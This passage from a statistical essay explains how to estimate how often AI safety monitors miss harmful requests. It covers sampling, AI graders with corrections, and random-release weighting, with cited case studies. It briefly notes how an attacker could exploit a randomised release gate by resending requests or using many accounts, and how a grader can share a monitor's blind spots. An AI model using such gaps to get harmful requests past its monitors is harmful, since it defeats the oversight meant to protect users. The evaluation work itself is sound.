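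Consequence labels record what happened in the world, like the repayments in D'Amour's example. Suppose a monitor blocks an AI agent's payments when they look fraudulent, and the developer defines fraud as a payment that the cardholder later disputes. A blocked payment produces no dispute. A reviewer can say that it looks suspicious, but this is a forecast from much the same evidence that the monitors used. The same applies to a scam filter judged by recipients' complaints, or a monitor of destructive commands judged by the data people lost. Reading or generating text cannot recover these labels for blocked cases. Even for released cases, they can take a long time to arrive. In the hotline data, the outcome was whether a child had been placed outside the home within 730 days of the call.

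Filling gaps in one kind of label with another kind is risky. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients who failed the test were to have an X-ray and those who passed got a telephone call a week or so later. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. Contrary to the plan, 181 patients who had passed also had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients' X-rays to estimate what X-rays would have shown for everyone, the probability that a patient who passed had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful.

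An analyst would make the same mistake by judging released requests on the model's response and blocked ones on the request alone. Suppose the model by itself would have refused 60% of the harmful requests in every group of the example. Labeling all requests by the request alone gives miss rates of 28% for the new monitor and 32% for the old one, and labeling them all by the response gives the same rates. With mixed labels, only 640 of the 1,600 released harmful requests still count as harmful, while all 3,400 blocked ones do. The new monitor then appears to miss 20% and the old one 16%, so both look better than they are, and the old monitor wrongly looks better than the new one.

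## Counting misses when harm is rare and graders make mistakes

The old monitor released all 987,000 requests that neither monitor would block, so their records are complete, unlike those of the blocked requests. A reviewer could label any of them, but labelling them all would cost too much. If reviewers label 10,000 picked at random, they will find about 10 harmful requests. Each labelled request stands for 98.7 in the group, so the estimate is about 1,000. Another random sample could easily contain 7 or 14 harmful requests, giving an estimate of about 690 or 1,380. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is roughly 315 requests.

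This number strongly affects the miss rate. It hardly affects the false-positive rate, because a few hundred requests barely change a total of 995,000 harmless ones. It doesn't affect the choice between the two monitors, since both miss every harmful request in the group.

### What a random sample can rule out

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 380 to 1,620 harmful requests. It assumes that chance errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only ten findings. For an exact binomial interval, the analyst finds the lowest harmful share at which ten or more findings would have a 2.5% chance, and the highest share at which ten or fewer would. These limits are 4.8 and 18.4 per 10,000, or about 470 and 1,810 requests in the group. With these limits, the new monitor's miss rate could be anywhere from about 20%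 to 38%, even if the analyst knew everything else in the example.

Suppose instead that reviewers label n requests and find no harm. The 95% upper limit on the harmful share is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. If n is 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%, or 987 requests in this group, slightly below the true number of 1,000. Reviewers would need to label about 30,000 requests and find no harm to rule out more than 100 harmful ones. A sample of 1,000 requests would contain no harmful ones about 36% of the time.

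The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on a miss rate only if n counts harmful cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the gate caught none of 23 confirmed defects in one batch, so by this rule its recall (the share of real defects it catches, or one minus the miss rate) is at most 13%. They also report 0 of 100 conversations as a recall figure, with an upper limit of 3.7%. But some of those conversations may not have contained a defect, so 3.7% is a limit on the flag rate.

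Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many randomly sampled cases an analyst must label to get a 95% interval within 20% of the estimate. If 10% of cases are harmful, 865 labels are enough. At 1% the number is 9,508, and at 0.1%, roughly the share in the example, it is 95,941, or about 1,600 hours of work at a minute per label.

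### Labelling more of the risky cases

Stratified sampling needs fewer labels. The analyst uses a classifier's score to divide the requests into groups called strata, labels a larger fraction of the risky strata, and weights each finding by the number of requests it represents. The example below divides the 987,000 requests this way, again with invented numbers.

| Classifier's score | Requests | Harmful | Labels | Expected findings | Each finding counts as |
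|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 20,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 60 | 10 |
| Middle | 167,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 7 | 42 |
| Low | 800,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 200 |

The analyst still labels 10,000 requests, but the standard error drops from 315 to about 195. A simple random sample would need about 26,000 labels to match that. The ideal number of labels for a stratum is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its requests that are harmful. The low-scoring stratum is so large that it still needs thousands of labels. Since p isn't known in advance, the analyst first estimates it by labeling a small pilot sample from each stratum.

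A bad classifier wastes labels but does not bias the estimate, because people make the final judgements and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. A separate classifier would probably sort these requests better than the new monitor's own score, which is below the threshold for every request in this group and will be lowest for the harm the monitor misses most completely.

The low-scoring stratum is also where the method can fail. There is about a 60% chance that its 4,000 labels include no harmful requests, in which case the estimate misses the 100 in the stratum. If the labels include one, the estimate adds 200. Worse, when the labels include none, the standard error calculated from them is zero, so the stratum's estimate looks certain.

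In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) saw intervals fail in what looks like the same way on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. They compared three methods that use a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform random sampling. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, and Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with weighted estimates of how often language models fail. Some were far below the true count, and others were far above it because a rare failure appeared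 once in the sample and dominated the total.

An analyst can guard against this by calculating an exact limit for any stratum with few or no findings. Even with 4,000 clean labels, the low-scoring stratum could still hold 600 harmful requests.

### Recall on Reddit

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that the term should mean precision and recall, because literal accuracy is misleading when violations are rare. They built a keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

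When the same comments, which were already labelled, were stratified in different ways, bins holding equal numbers of comments worked better than bins covering equal ranges of score. Using a pilot to decide which bins needed more labels also worked better than labelling every bin equally. The best combination reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. Using too many bins wasted labels on the pilot.

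Wei and colleagues then estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They collected up to 100,000 comments from each and scored them with a classifier trained on attacks from a different community. They divided the scores into eight equal-sized bins and labelled 50 comments per bin. The table shows their recall figures as miss rates, along with the number of labels they calculated for 20% precision.

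| Community | Visible comments that are attacks | Comments removed | Miss rate if every removal was an attack | Labels needed, random | Labels needed, stratified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 90% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 87% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 85% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 82% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
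| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 59% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 16% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

The researchers lacked complete records of removed comments, so they assumed that every removal was a correctly identified attack. The true miss rates are therefore probably higher. The assumption is least believable for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove many comments for being off topic.

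The paper's confidence intervals look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, it gives an estimate of 1.5% with a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%, but 1.5% of the 400 labels per community is only six attacks. Even in the most favourable case, with all six in one bin, the standard formula gives an interval of about 0.4% to 2.6%. The miss rate could then be between about 5% and 26%, before accounting for uncertainty about the removals. The conclusion for r/politics is safe because visible attacks outnumber all removals by nine to one.

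### Two samples for Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderators' decisions, so outsiders can examine both what they flagged and what they left alone. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used separate samples to measure precision and recall. For precision, they judged 1,000 posts that the service had tagged as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the tags. That sample contained no misses, so for recall they judged 1,000 random posts. They found 27 unsafe ones, of which the service had tagged 6, or 22%. Those six were the only tagged posts in the random sample, too few to measure precision reliably.

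The service caught 6 of 27 unsafe posts, and the exact 95% interval for its catch rate is about 9% to 42%. A thousand labels therefore established little more than that the service misses over half of unsafe posts. Its automated tags caught 6 of the 10 posts they should have covered. Its manual tags caught none of the other 17, probably because moderators rarely see such posts unless someone reports them.

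The precision figure depends on how the researchers drew their sample. They took about 111 posts from each of nine categories, but the service uses some tags far more than others. In 2025 it applied the "porn" tag about 7.4 million times and the "rude" tag about 220,000 times. The researchers agreed with every "porn" tag they checked but only 51% of the "rude" tags. If we weight the nine categories by how often the service used them, precision is about 95%.

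Singh and colleagues also searched for misses directly. For each of 336 tagged images, they found the most similar untagged post among 40 million, and 36 of these were unsafe posts that the automated system had missed. In 22 cases the image classifier's score was just below a threshold, and in 14 the rules left out the relevant category. A developer could use a search like this to repair a monitor, but not to estimate its miss rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find each missed post.

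Human reviewers make mistakes too. Singh and colleagues' two main reviewers disagreed about 173 of the 2,000 posts, often because they saw a reply without the post it answered. In the chatbot example, reviewers who wrongly marked one harmless request in a thousand as harmful would report about 20 harmful requests in the sample of 10,000, instead of the true 10. A second person should check every request marked as harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

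### When an AI does the grading

A language model can grade all 987,000 requests for the price of computing time. If it catches 90% of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 986,000 harmless ones, it will flag 900 harmful requests and 4,930 harmless ones. Its count of harmful requests would be 5,830 instead of 1,000.

An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It rearranges the identity that links a flag rate to the two error rates:

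harmful share = (grader's flag rate − grader's false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − grader's miss rate − grader's false-positive rate)

In numbers of requests, this is (5,830 − 4,935) ÷ 0.895, or 1,000. If the analyst believes the false-positive rate is 0.4%, the result is (5,830 − 3,948) ÷ 0.896, or 2,100, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point has doubled the answer. If the analyst believes the rate is 0.6%, the answer is negative.

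Few developers could measure the false-positive rate that precisely. If people label 10,000 harmless requests to check the grader, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.36% to 0.64%, and the corrected count has a standard error of nearly 800. The standard error was 315 with 10,000 human labels and no grader.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for when a corrected AI grader does better than using the same human labels for a direct count. To meet it in this example, the grader's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.07%. The condition is easiest to meet when about half of all cases are positive, as in comparisons of which chatbot gave the better answer. Even there, none of the seven AI judges that Lee and colleagues tested on one benchmark met it, though one did on another.

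Researchers already use the correction on AI judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decides whether two reviews of a scientific paper make the same criticism. The judge caught 87.1% of real matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. With these error rates, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%. The correction failed for a film catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026). The estimate of one of the judge's error rates was based on three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

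### Combining AI grades with human labels

In prediction-powered inference, or PPI, people label a random sample of the cases that the AI grader has graded, and the analyst measures how far the grader's total differs from theirs. This method doesn't require separate estimates of the grader's two error rates. In the sample of 10,000, the grader flags about 59 requests and people find 10, an excess of 49. Scaled up to the whole group, the excess is about 4,830, and subtracting that from the grader's total of 5,830 leaves an estimate of 1,000.

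Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. But PPI's standard error here is about 700, more than twice what it would be if we ignored the AI grades, because most of the grader's flags are false alarms and their number varies by chance from sample to sample.

A tuned version called PPI++ starts with the human estimate and adds only a fraction of the adjustment calculated from the AI grades, using the fraction that minimises the variance. Here the best fraction is about 0.15, and the standard error is about 290. A grader that catches 90% of harm therefore improves the estimate only about as much as 1,600 extra human labels would.

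The gain is larger for common outcomes and accurate graders. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using only 41 to 49 human labels per pair. Each side won about half the time. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, given the grader's error rates.

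When harm is rare, the grader is much more useful for choosing which requests people label. Suppose people label 1,750 of the 5,830 requests it flagged and 8,250 of the requests it didn't flag. This is stratified sampling with two strata, and the standard error is about 120. A simple random sample would need almost 70,000 labels to match that. The earlier caution about strata with few findings still applies, because people will probably find at most one harmful request among the 8,250.

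*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends PPI from simple shares to a classifier's miss rate, false-positive rate and AUC. The method also lets people label some kinds of case more often than others, if the analyst knows each case's chance of being labeled. The prediction can be the score of the monitor under test, so a developer may not need a separate grader. That score must take a range of values, because a monitor measured against its own yes-or-no verdicts would show no errors, so those verdicts add nothing to the estimate.

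### Errors the grader shares with the new monitor

A developer might well build the grader and the new monitor from the same language model, or train them on similar data, and both may then overlook the same harmful requests. Suppose the grader labels all one million requests in the example, and people remove its false alarms by checking everything it marks as harmful. It finds 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful requests. If the 500 it overlooks are a random selection, the new monitor appears to miss 28% of harmful requests, which is its true miss rate.

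Now suppose all 500 are among the 1,400 that the new monitor also misses. The grader finds only 900 of those misses, so the new monitor appears to miss 900 of 4,500, or 20%. Correcting for the grader's 90% catch rate doesn't help, because it scales up the misses and the catches by the same factor. The grader's errors can also exaggerate the new monitor's improvement over the old one. If the 500 are spread evenly over the new monitor's misses, it appears to have 343 fewer misses than the old monitor, when the true difference is 200. Similarly, if the grader and the new monitor both mistake harmless chemistry questions for weapons requests, the grader will count some of the new monitor's false positives as correct flags.

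*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can go badly wrong when a grader's accuracy depends on what it is grading. Two AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured each judge by its catch rate minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

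The requests that neither monitor blocked carry the same risk, because they include the harm that both monitors missed. A grader that catches 90% of harm in a test set might catch only 50% here. It would then flag 5,430 requests, and the correction would give an estimate of about 550 harmful requests when there are really 1,000. PPI avoids this error if people label a random sample of this group. It can go wrong if the analyst reuses human labels from a test set with a different share of harm, as Lee and colleagues show. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of harm differs, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same.

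The safest course is to have people label some requests from each of the four groups in the example and estimate the grader's errors separately for each group. The labellers should not see the grader's or the monitors' verdicts while they work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a form that showed human labellers the AI judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this biases their answers towards that verdict. Labels collected this way will make the grader look more accurate than it is.

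## Estimates that weight logged cases by their chance of release

Human reviewers and AI graders can estimate how much harm there is among the requests the old monitor released. They are less help with the blocked requests if the label depends on what happens after a request goes ahead. A developer can collect some of those labels by having the gate release each flagged request with probability one in twenty. Each flagged request released this way then counts as twenty flagged requests in the estimate.

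### Releasing 5% at random

In the example of one million requests, the old monitor flags 10,000. With a 5% release rule, about 500 of them go ahead, and about 170 of those are harmful.

| Group | Requests | Released | Harmful among released | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both monitors flag | 6,000 | 300 | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Only the old monitor flags | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
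| Only the new monitor flags | 3,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Neither flags | 987,000 | 987,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The new monitor misses the harmful requests in the second and fourth rows, which total 1,400 of 5,000. Its true miss rate is therefore 28%, which the analyst could not calculate when the old monitor blocked everything it flagged.

To write this as a formula, number the logged requests from 1 to n. For request i:

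- Fᵢ is 1 if the new monitor flags the request in replay, and 0 if it does not.
- Yᵢ is 1 if the request is harmful, and 0 if it is harmless.
- Rᵢ is 1 if the request went ahead, and 0 if the gate blocked it.
- pᵢ is the release probability, which is 1 for requests the old monitor did not flag and 0.05 for those it did.
- wᵢ is the weight, Rᵢ ÷ pᵢ.

With Σ meaning the sum over all n requests, the estimates are:

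miss rate = Σ wᵢ(1 − Fᵢ)Yᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢYᵢ

false-positive rate = Σ wᵢFᵢ(1 − Yᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ(1 − Yᵢ)

A blocked request has a weight of zero, so its unknown label never enters either sum.

The estimates depend on which requests the gate happens to release. If M is the miss rate and H is the number of harmful requests, the standard error of the miss rate is approximately:

√[Σ Yᵢ(1 − Fᵢ − M)² × (1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ] ÷ H

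Only the 3,400 harmful requests that the old monitor flagged contribute to the standard error, because pᵢ is 1 for the rest. The new monitor misses 400 of them and catches 3,000, so the standard error is √[19 × (400 × 0.72² + 3,000 × 0.28²)] ÷ 5,000, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 24% to 32%. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.54%, with a standard error of about 0.02 points.

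These figures assume a correct label for every request that went ahead, which no developer could afford. If people label only some of them, pᵢ becomes the chance of release multiplied by the chance of labelling. The best labelling scheme described earlier, in which an AI grader chose what people should check, estimated the number of harmful requests that neither monitor flags with a standard error of about 120. That raises the standard error of the miss rate to about 2.5 percentage points. If people instead labelled 10,000 requests picked at random from the group that neither monitor flags, the standard error of the miss rate would be 4.9 points, and most of the uncertainty would come from ordinary released traffic.

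### What the weights assume

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions for estimating error rates from outcomes that exist only under one decision. A gate that draws its own random numbers to decide which cases to release meets most of these conditions by design.

The release probabilities must be right. If the software really releases 5% of flagged requests but the log records 10%, the analyst will count each released request as ten instead of twenty and halve the estimated harm. The analyst can check the probabilities by adding up the weights of the flagged requests that went ahead. In the example, the total should be 10,000, give or take 900.

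The estimate also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case it covers had some chance of release, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of request that was never released.

These estimates require release to be unrelated to harm among requests with the same recorded features. This is guaranteed if random numbers determine which requests are released. It may not hold if human reviewers overturn some of the old monitor's blocks, for the reasons given earlier, even if the analyst estimates the chance of release from the recorded features.

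Finally, releasing one request must not change the outcome of another. Chatbot users can easily break this condition by rephrasing a blocked request and trying again.

### Four ways to count the harm

Replay tells the analyst how many requests are in each group, so both error rates follow once the analyst has estimated how many of them are harmful. Four common estimators do this. For a group of N requests, with each sum now running over that group:

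| Estimator | Estimated number of harmful requests | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Σ wᵢYᵢ | Labels of released requests, release probabilities |
| Self-normalised weighting | N × Σ wᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ | The same, and the size of the group |
| Direct method | Σ mᵢ | A model's prediction mᵢ of the chance that request i is harmful |
| Doubly robust | Σ [mᵢ + wᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ)] | Labels, release probabilities and predictions |

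The method used so far is called **inverse propensity weighting**. Its estimates are correct on average as long as the release probabilities are correct. Its weakness is variance, which grows roughly with the range of the weights (*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, 2016).

**Self-normalised weighting** corrects for a lucky or unlucky draw. Suppose the gate happens to release 220 of the 4,000 requests that only the old monitor flags, instead of 200, and 22 are harmful. Plain weighting gives 440 harmful requests. The self-normalised estimate is 4,000 × 22 ÷ 220, or 400. If the analyst does this separately for each of the two groups the old monitor flagged, the standard error of the miss rate falls from 1.8 to 1.5 points, about as much as it would if the gate released 7% of flagged requests instead of 5%. An error that multiplies every weight in a group by the same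 factor cancels out. Errors that vary from request to request do not, and the method gives no answer for a group in which nothing went ahead. (Normalising over the whole log would leave the miss rate unchanged, because it is already a ratio of two weighted sums.)

**The direct method** needs no release probabilities. The analyst trains a model on labelled requests, uses it to predict the chance of harm for every request, and adds up the predictions. The analyst can use this method even if the log has no random releases, but then the model learns only from requests the old monitor passed. For example, a very crude model might use only the new monitor's verdict. Among the requests the old monitor passed, 20% of those the new monitor flags are harmful, and 0.1% of the others. Applying these shares to the blocked requests gives an estimate of 1,200 harmful requests among those both monitors flag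 and 4 among those only the old monitor flags. The true numbers are 3,000 and 400. The new monitor's estimated miss rate is therefore 36%, and a larger log would not bring it closer to the true rate of 28%. A better model would reduce the error, but the analyst can't tell by how much without labels for blocked requests.

**The doubly robust estimator** starts with the model's predictions and corrects them using the random releases. Among the 300 released requests that both monitors flag, the crude model predicts 60 harmful ones, but people find 150, which is 90 more. Each released request represents 20 requests, so the analyst adds 90 × 20 = 1,800 to the original estimate of 1,200 and gets 3,000. Prediction-powered inference, which combines AI grades with a random sample of human labels, works the same way. Coston and colleagues apply the correction to both the numerator and the denominator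 of each error rate.

### One wrong component or two

The doubly robust estimator gets its name because it is right on average as long as either the release probabilities or the predictions are right. The table shows a test of this on the 4,000 requests that only the old monitor flags. The true harmful rate is 10% and the true release rate is 5%, so the gate releases 200 requests, 20 of them harmful.

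| Release probability the analyst uses | Share the model predicts is harmful | Inverse propensity weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% (right) | 10% (right) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 5% (right) | 20% | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 10% | 10% (right) | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| 1% | 20% | 2,000 | 800 | −1,200 |

In the second row, the model predicts 800 harmful requests, including 40 among the 200 released, but people find only 20 among those released. Multiplying the excess of 20 by the correct weight of 20 gives 400, which is exactly how much the model overestimated the total. In the third row, the weight is wrong, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the model predicts 20 harmful releases and people find 20. When both the model and the weight are wrong, the analyst multiplies a real discrepancy by the wrong weight. A weight of 10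 removes only half of the model's error, and a weight of 100 subtracts five times the error.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) prove the general rule in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. Let Δ be the predicted chance of harm minus the true chance, and let δ be 1 minus the true release probability divided by the assumed one. The direct method's bias is the average of Δ, and the doubly robust estimator's bias is the average of Δ × δ. The doubly robust estimator is therefore unbiased if either the predicted chances of harm or the assumed release probabilities are correct. The rule also explains why the last row is so bad. When the assumed release probability is too high, δ cannot exceed 1, but when it is too low, δ can be any negative number, and in the last row it is −4.

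Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested what happens when both components are slightly wrong. They simulated a population whose average outcome was 210, with about half of the outcomes missing, and drew 1,000 samples from it. Their wrong models used distorted versions of the real variables but looked trustworthy, and their fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right models. The table gives the root-mean-square error with 1,000 cases per sample. (The weighting here is self-normalised.)

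| Estimator | Both models right | Only release model wrong | Only prediction model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighting | 1.81 | 12.10 | 1.81 | 12.10 |
| Direct method (regression) | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Doubly robust | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.75 | 157.21 |

A few samples with enormous weights account for much of the root-mean-square error of 157, but the doubly robust estimator also did worse than regression alone in ordinary samples. With both models wrong, its median error was 5.3, compared with 1.2 for regression. Its root-mean-square error was only 13 with 200 cases per sample, so more data made it worse.

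Dudík and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), a longer version of their work, states that the method "virtually always improves on" inverse propensity weighting. The two results are compatible. In Dudík and colleagues' tests on nine public datasets, the computer revealed one outcome per case at random, so the analyst knew every probability exactly, whereas Kang and Schafer's analyst had to estimate the probabilities.

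If a developer's gate releases cases at random and records the probabilities, the doubly robust estimator is the natural choice, because a poor outcome model can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. If the developer instead has to estimate those probabilities by reconstructing why human reviewers overturned certain blocks, it makes sense to calculate the direct estimate as well, and to distrust both if they are far apart.

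Coston and colleagues used the doubly robust estimator without a random gate, on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. They compared two models that predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months if nobody investigated. The models looked equally good on the calls that workers had not investigated, which correspond to a monitor's released requests, but one looked better on the doubly robust estimate. No one could know what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the team checked the result against a different outcome. Among children whom the authorities later placed outside the home, the model with the better estimate would have selected 73% for investigation, and the other a little over half.

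### Random release at Stripe

The payments company Stripe has used random release to evaluate a system that blocks card fraud. The labels are cardholders' disputes, which are consequences in the sense used earlier and often arrive weeks after the payment.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat (2018) describes a company that trains a fraud model on nine months of payments and then blocks every payment that scores above 50. A year later, the company trains a second model with the same method and amount of data, and it looks much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model having blocked the fraud that the second needed to learn from and be tested on, rather than to fraudsters adapting.

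Stripe's first remedy was to let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | Allowed | Fraudulent among allowed | Each counts as | Estimated fraudulent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

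The model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments. Its recall is therefore 89%, and its miss rate 11%. The same figures imply that it flags about 20,000 of 910,000 legitimate payments, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. (Real fraud is much rarer. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000, so a real estimate would rest on far fewer cases.)

Manapat argues that releasing the same 5% of payments at every score is wasteful. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so the company loses money and learns little by letting it through, whereas one that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Stripe therefore made the release probability fall as the score rises, down to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. Manapat compares this to a budget. The risk team might accept $10,000 a month in fraud that the company deliberately lets through,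 and the company should spend most of that near the threshold.

For each payment, the software records the score, the release probability, what the model alone would have done and what the gate did. The analyst keeps the payments that went ahead and weights each by 1 divided by its release probability. In a small example, two payments scored below 50 and have a weight of 1 each, and one of them was fraudulent. Of the two that scored above 50, the lower-scoring one has a weight of 4 and was legitimate, and the other has a weight of 5 and was fraudulent. After weighting, a threshold of 50 catches 5 of 6 fraudulent payments, and 5 of the 9 flagged payments are fraudulent. Raising the threshold to 62 would leave recall at 5 of 6 and remove the false alarm. An analyst can test any number of thresholds or new models on the same records, whereas a live trial compares only the versions that are running.

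When Stripe first plotted precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the estimates fluctuated. Some payments had gone through with a probability of one in 10,000, so each had a weight of 10,000 and could shift the estimates when it entered or left the window. Capping the weights would make the estimates steadier but would undercount the fraud those payments represent.

The doubly robust estimator handles these payments better. It also fits Manapat's reasoning better, since plain weighting doesn't use the model's near-certain predictions. If the model gives such a payment a 99% chance of fraud and the payment is fraudulent, the correction is 10,000 × 0.01, or 100 payments, instead of the 10,000 that plain weighting would add. If the payment is legitimate, the correction is −9,900.

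A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ², which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's advice to reject an estimate when this number is below 1% of the actual sample size. For a miss rate, the analyst should calculate the effective sample size on the harmful cases alone, because only they determine that rate. With 5% release in the chatbot example, the effective sample size is 85% of the actual number for all released requests, but only about 20% (359 of 1,770) for the harmful ones.

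Manapat also warns that payments are not independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so the company should make one random decision for the whole checkout session. If a chatbot's gate draws a new number for every request, an attacker who sends the same forbidden request 14 times has a better-than-even chance of getting it through at least once. Making one draw per user prevents this but makes the estimate less precise. If the 3,400 harmful requests in the example came from 340 users who each sent ten similar ones, the standard error of the miss rate would rise from 1.8 to about 5.8 points. With one draw per user, an attacker with many accounts will also eventually find one that the gate never blocks.

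### How much harm to let through

Releasing more flagged requests gives a more precise estimate but lets more harm through. For the chatbot example, with an independent draw for each request and correct labels throughout:

| Share of flagged requests released | Harmful requests released | Standard error of the miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 17 | 5.9 points |
| 1% | 34 | 4.2 points |
| 5% | 170 | 1.8 points |
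| 10% | 340 | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 680 | 0.8 points |

Over most of this range, halving the standard error takes about four times as much harm. At the low end, the estimate depends on a handful of cases. With a 0.5% release rate, the analyst can expect to see two harmful requests that only the old monitor flags, and each counts as 200 misses. Seeing one fewer would lower the estimated miss rate from 28% to 25%. Cronin and Vickers found even larger swings in their hypothetical example of a cancer scan, where the corrected catch rate rose from 77% to 87% if doctors happened to verify one missed cancer instead of two.

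A developer can often get more information with less harm by choosing which requests to release. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) studies how to collect data for comparing an old decision rule with a new one. Without a safety limit, its solution tries each action in proportion to the difference in how often the two rules use it, so it never tries an action that both use equally often.

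Applied to monitors, this means releasing only requests that the old monitor flags and the new one does not. In the example, the new monitor has 200 fewer misses than the old one. If the gate releases 5% of all flagged requests, or 500, the estimate of this difference has a standard error of 87. If it instead released 500 of the 4,000 requests that only the old monitor flags, the standard error would be about 53, and 50 of the released requests would be harmful instead of 170. These requests would also go through anyway after the switch. However, the developer would learn only which monitor misses less, not either miss rate, because the 6,000 requests that both flag would remain unlabelled.

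Wan and colleagues also add a safety limit. While collecting data, the system must keep at least a fraction 1 − ε of the old rule's average reward, whatever the unknown rewards turn out to be. A monitor that normally blocks everything it flags can therefore release each flagged request with probability at most ε. The limit can be looser if there is already data about the rewards.

Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, use a similar limit but want to learn about every action equally well. They show that the usual practice of mixing the old rule with uniformly random choices can be inefficient. In their example, the old rule chooses among three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the new rule must keep 80% of the old rule's reward. Uniform mixing raises the rarest action to 20.5%. Their method gives the spare probability to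 the rarest actions first, which brings the two rarer actions to 26% each. It has this advantage only if the old rule uses at least three different probabilities. The method could therefore help with a gate that allows, refuses or asks a person, but uniform mixing is already the best choice by their measure for a gate that only allows or blocks.

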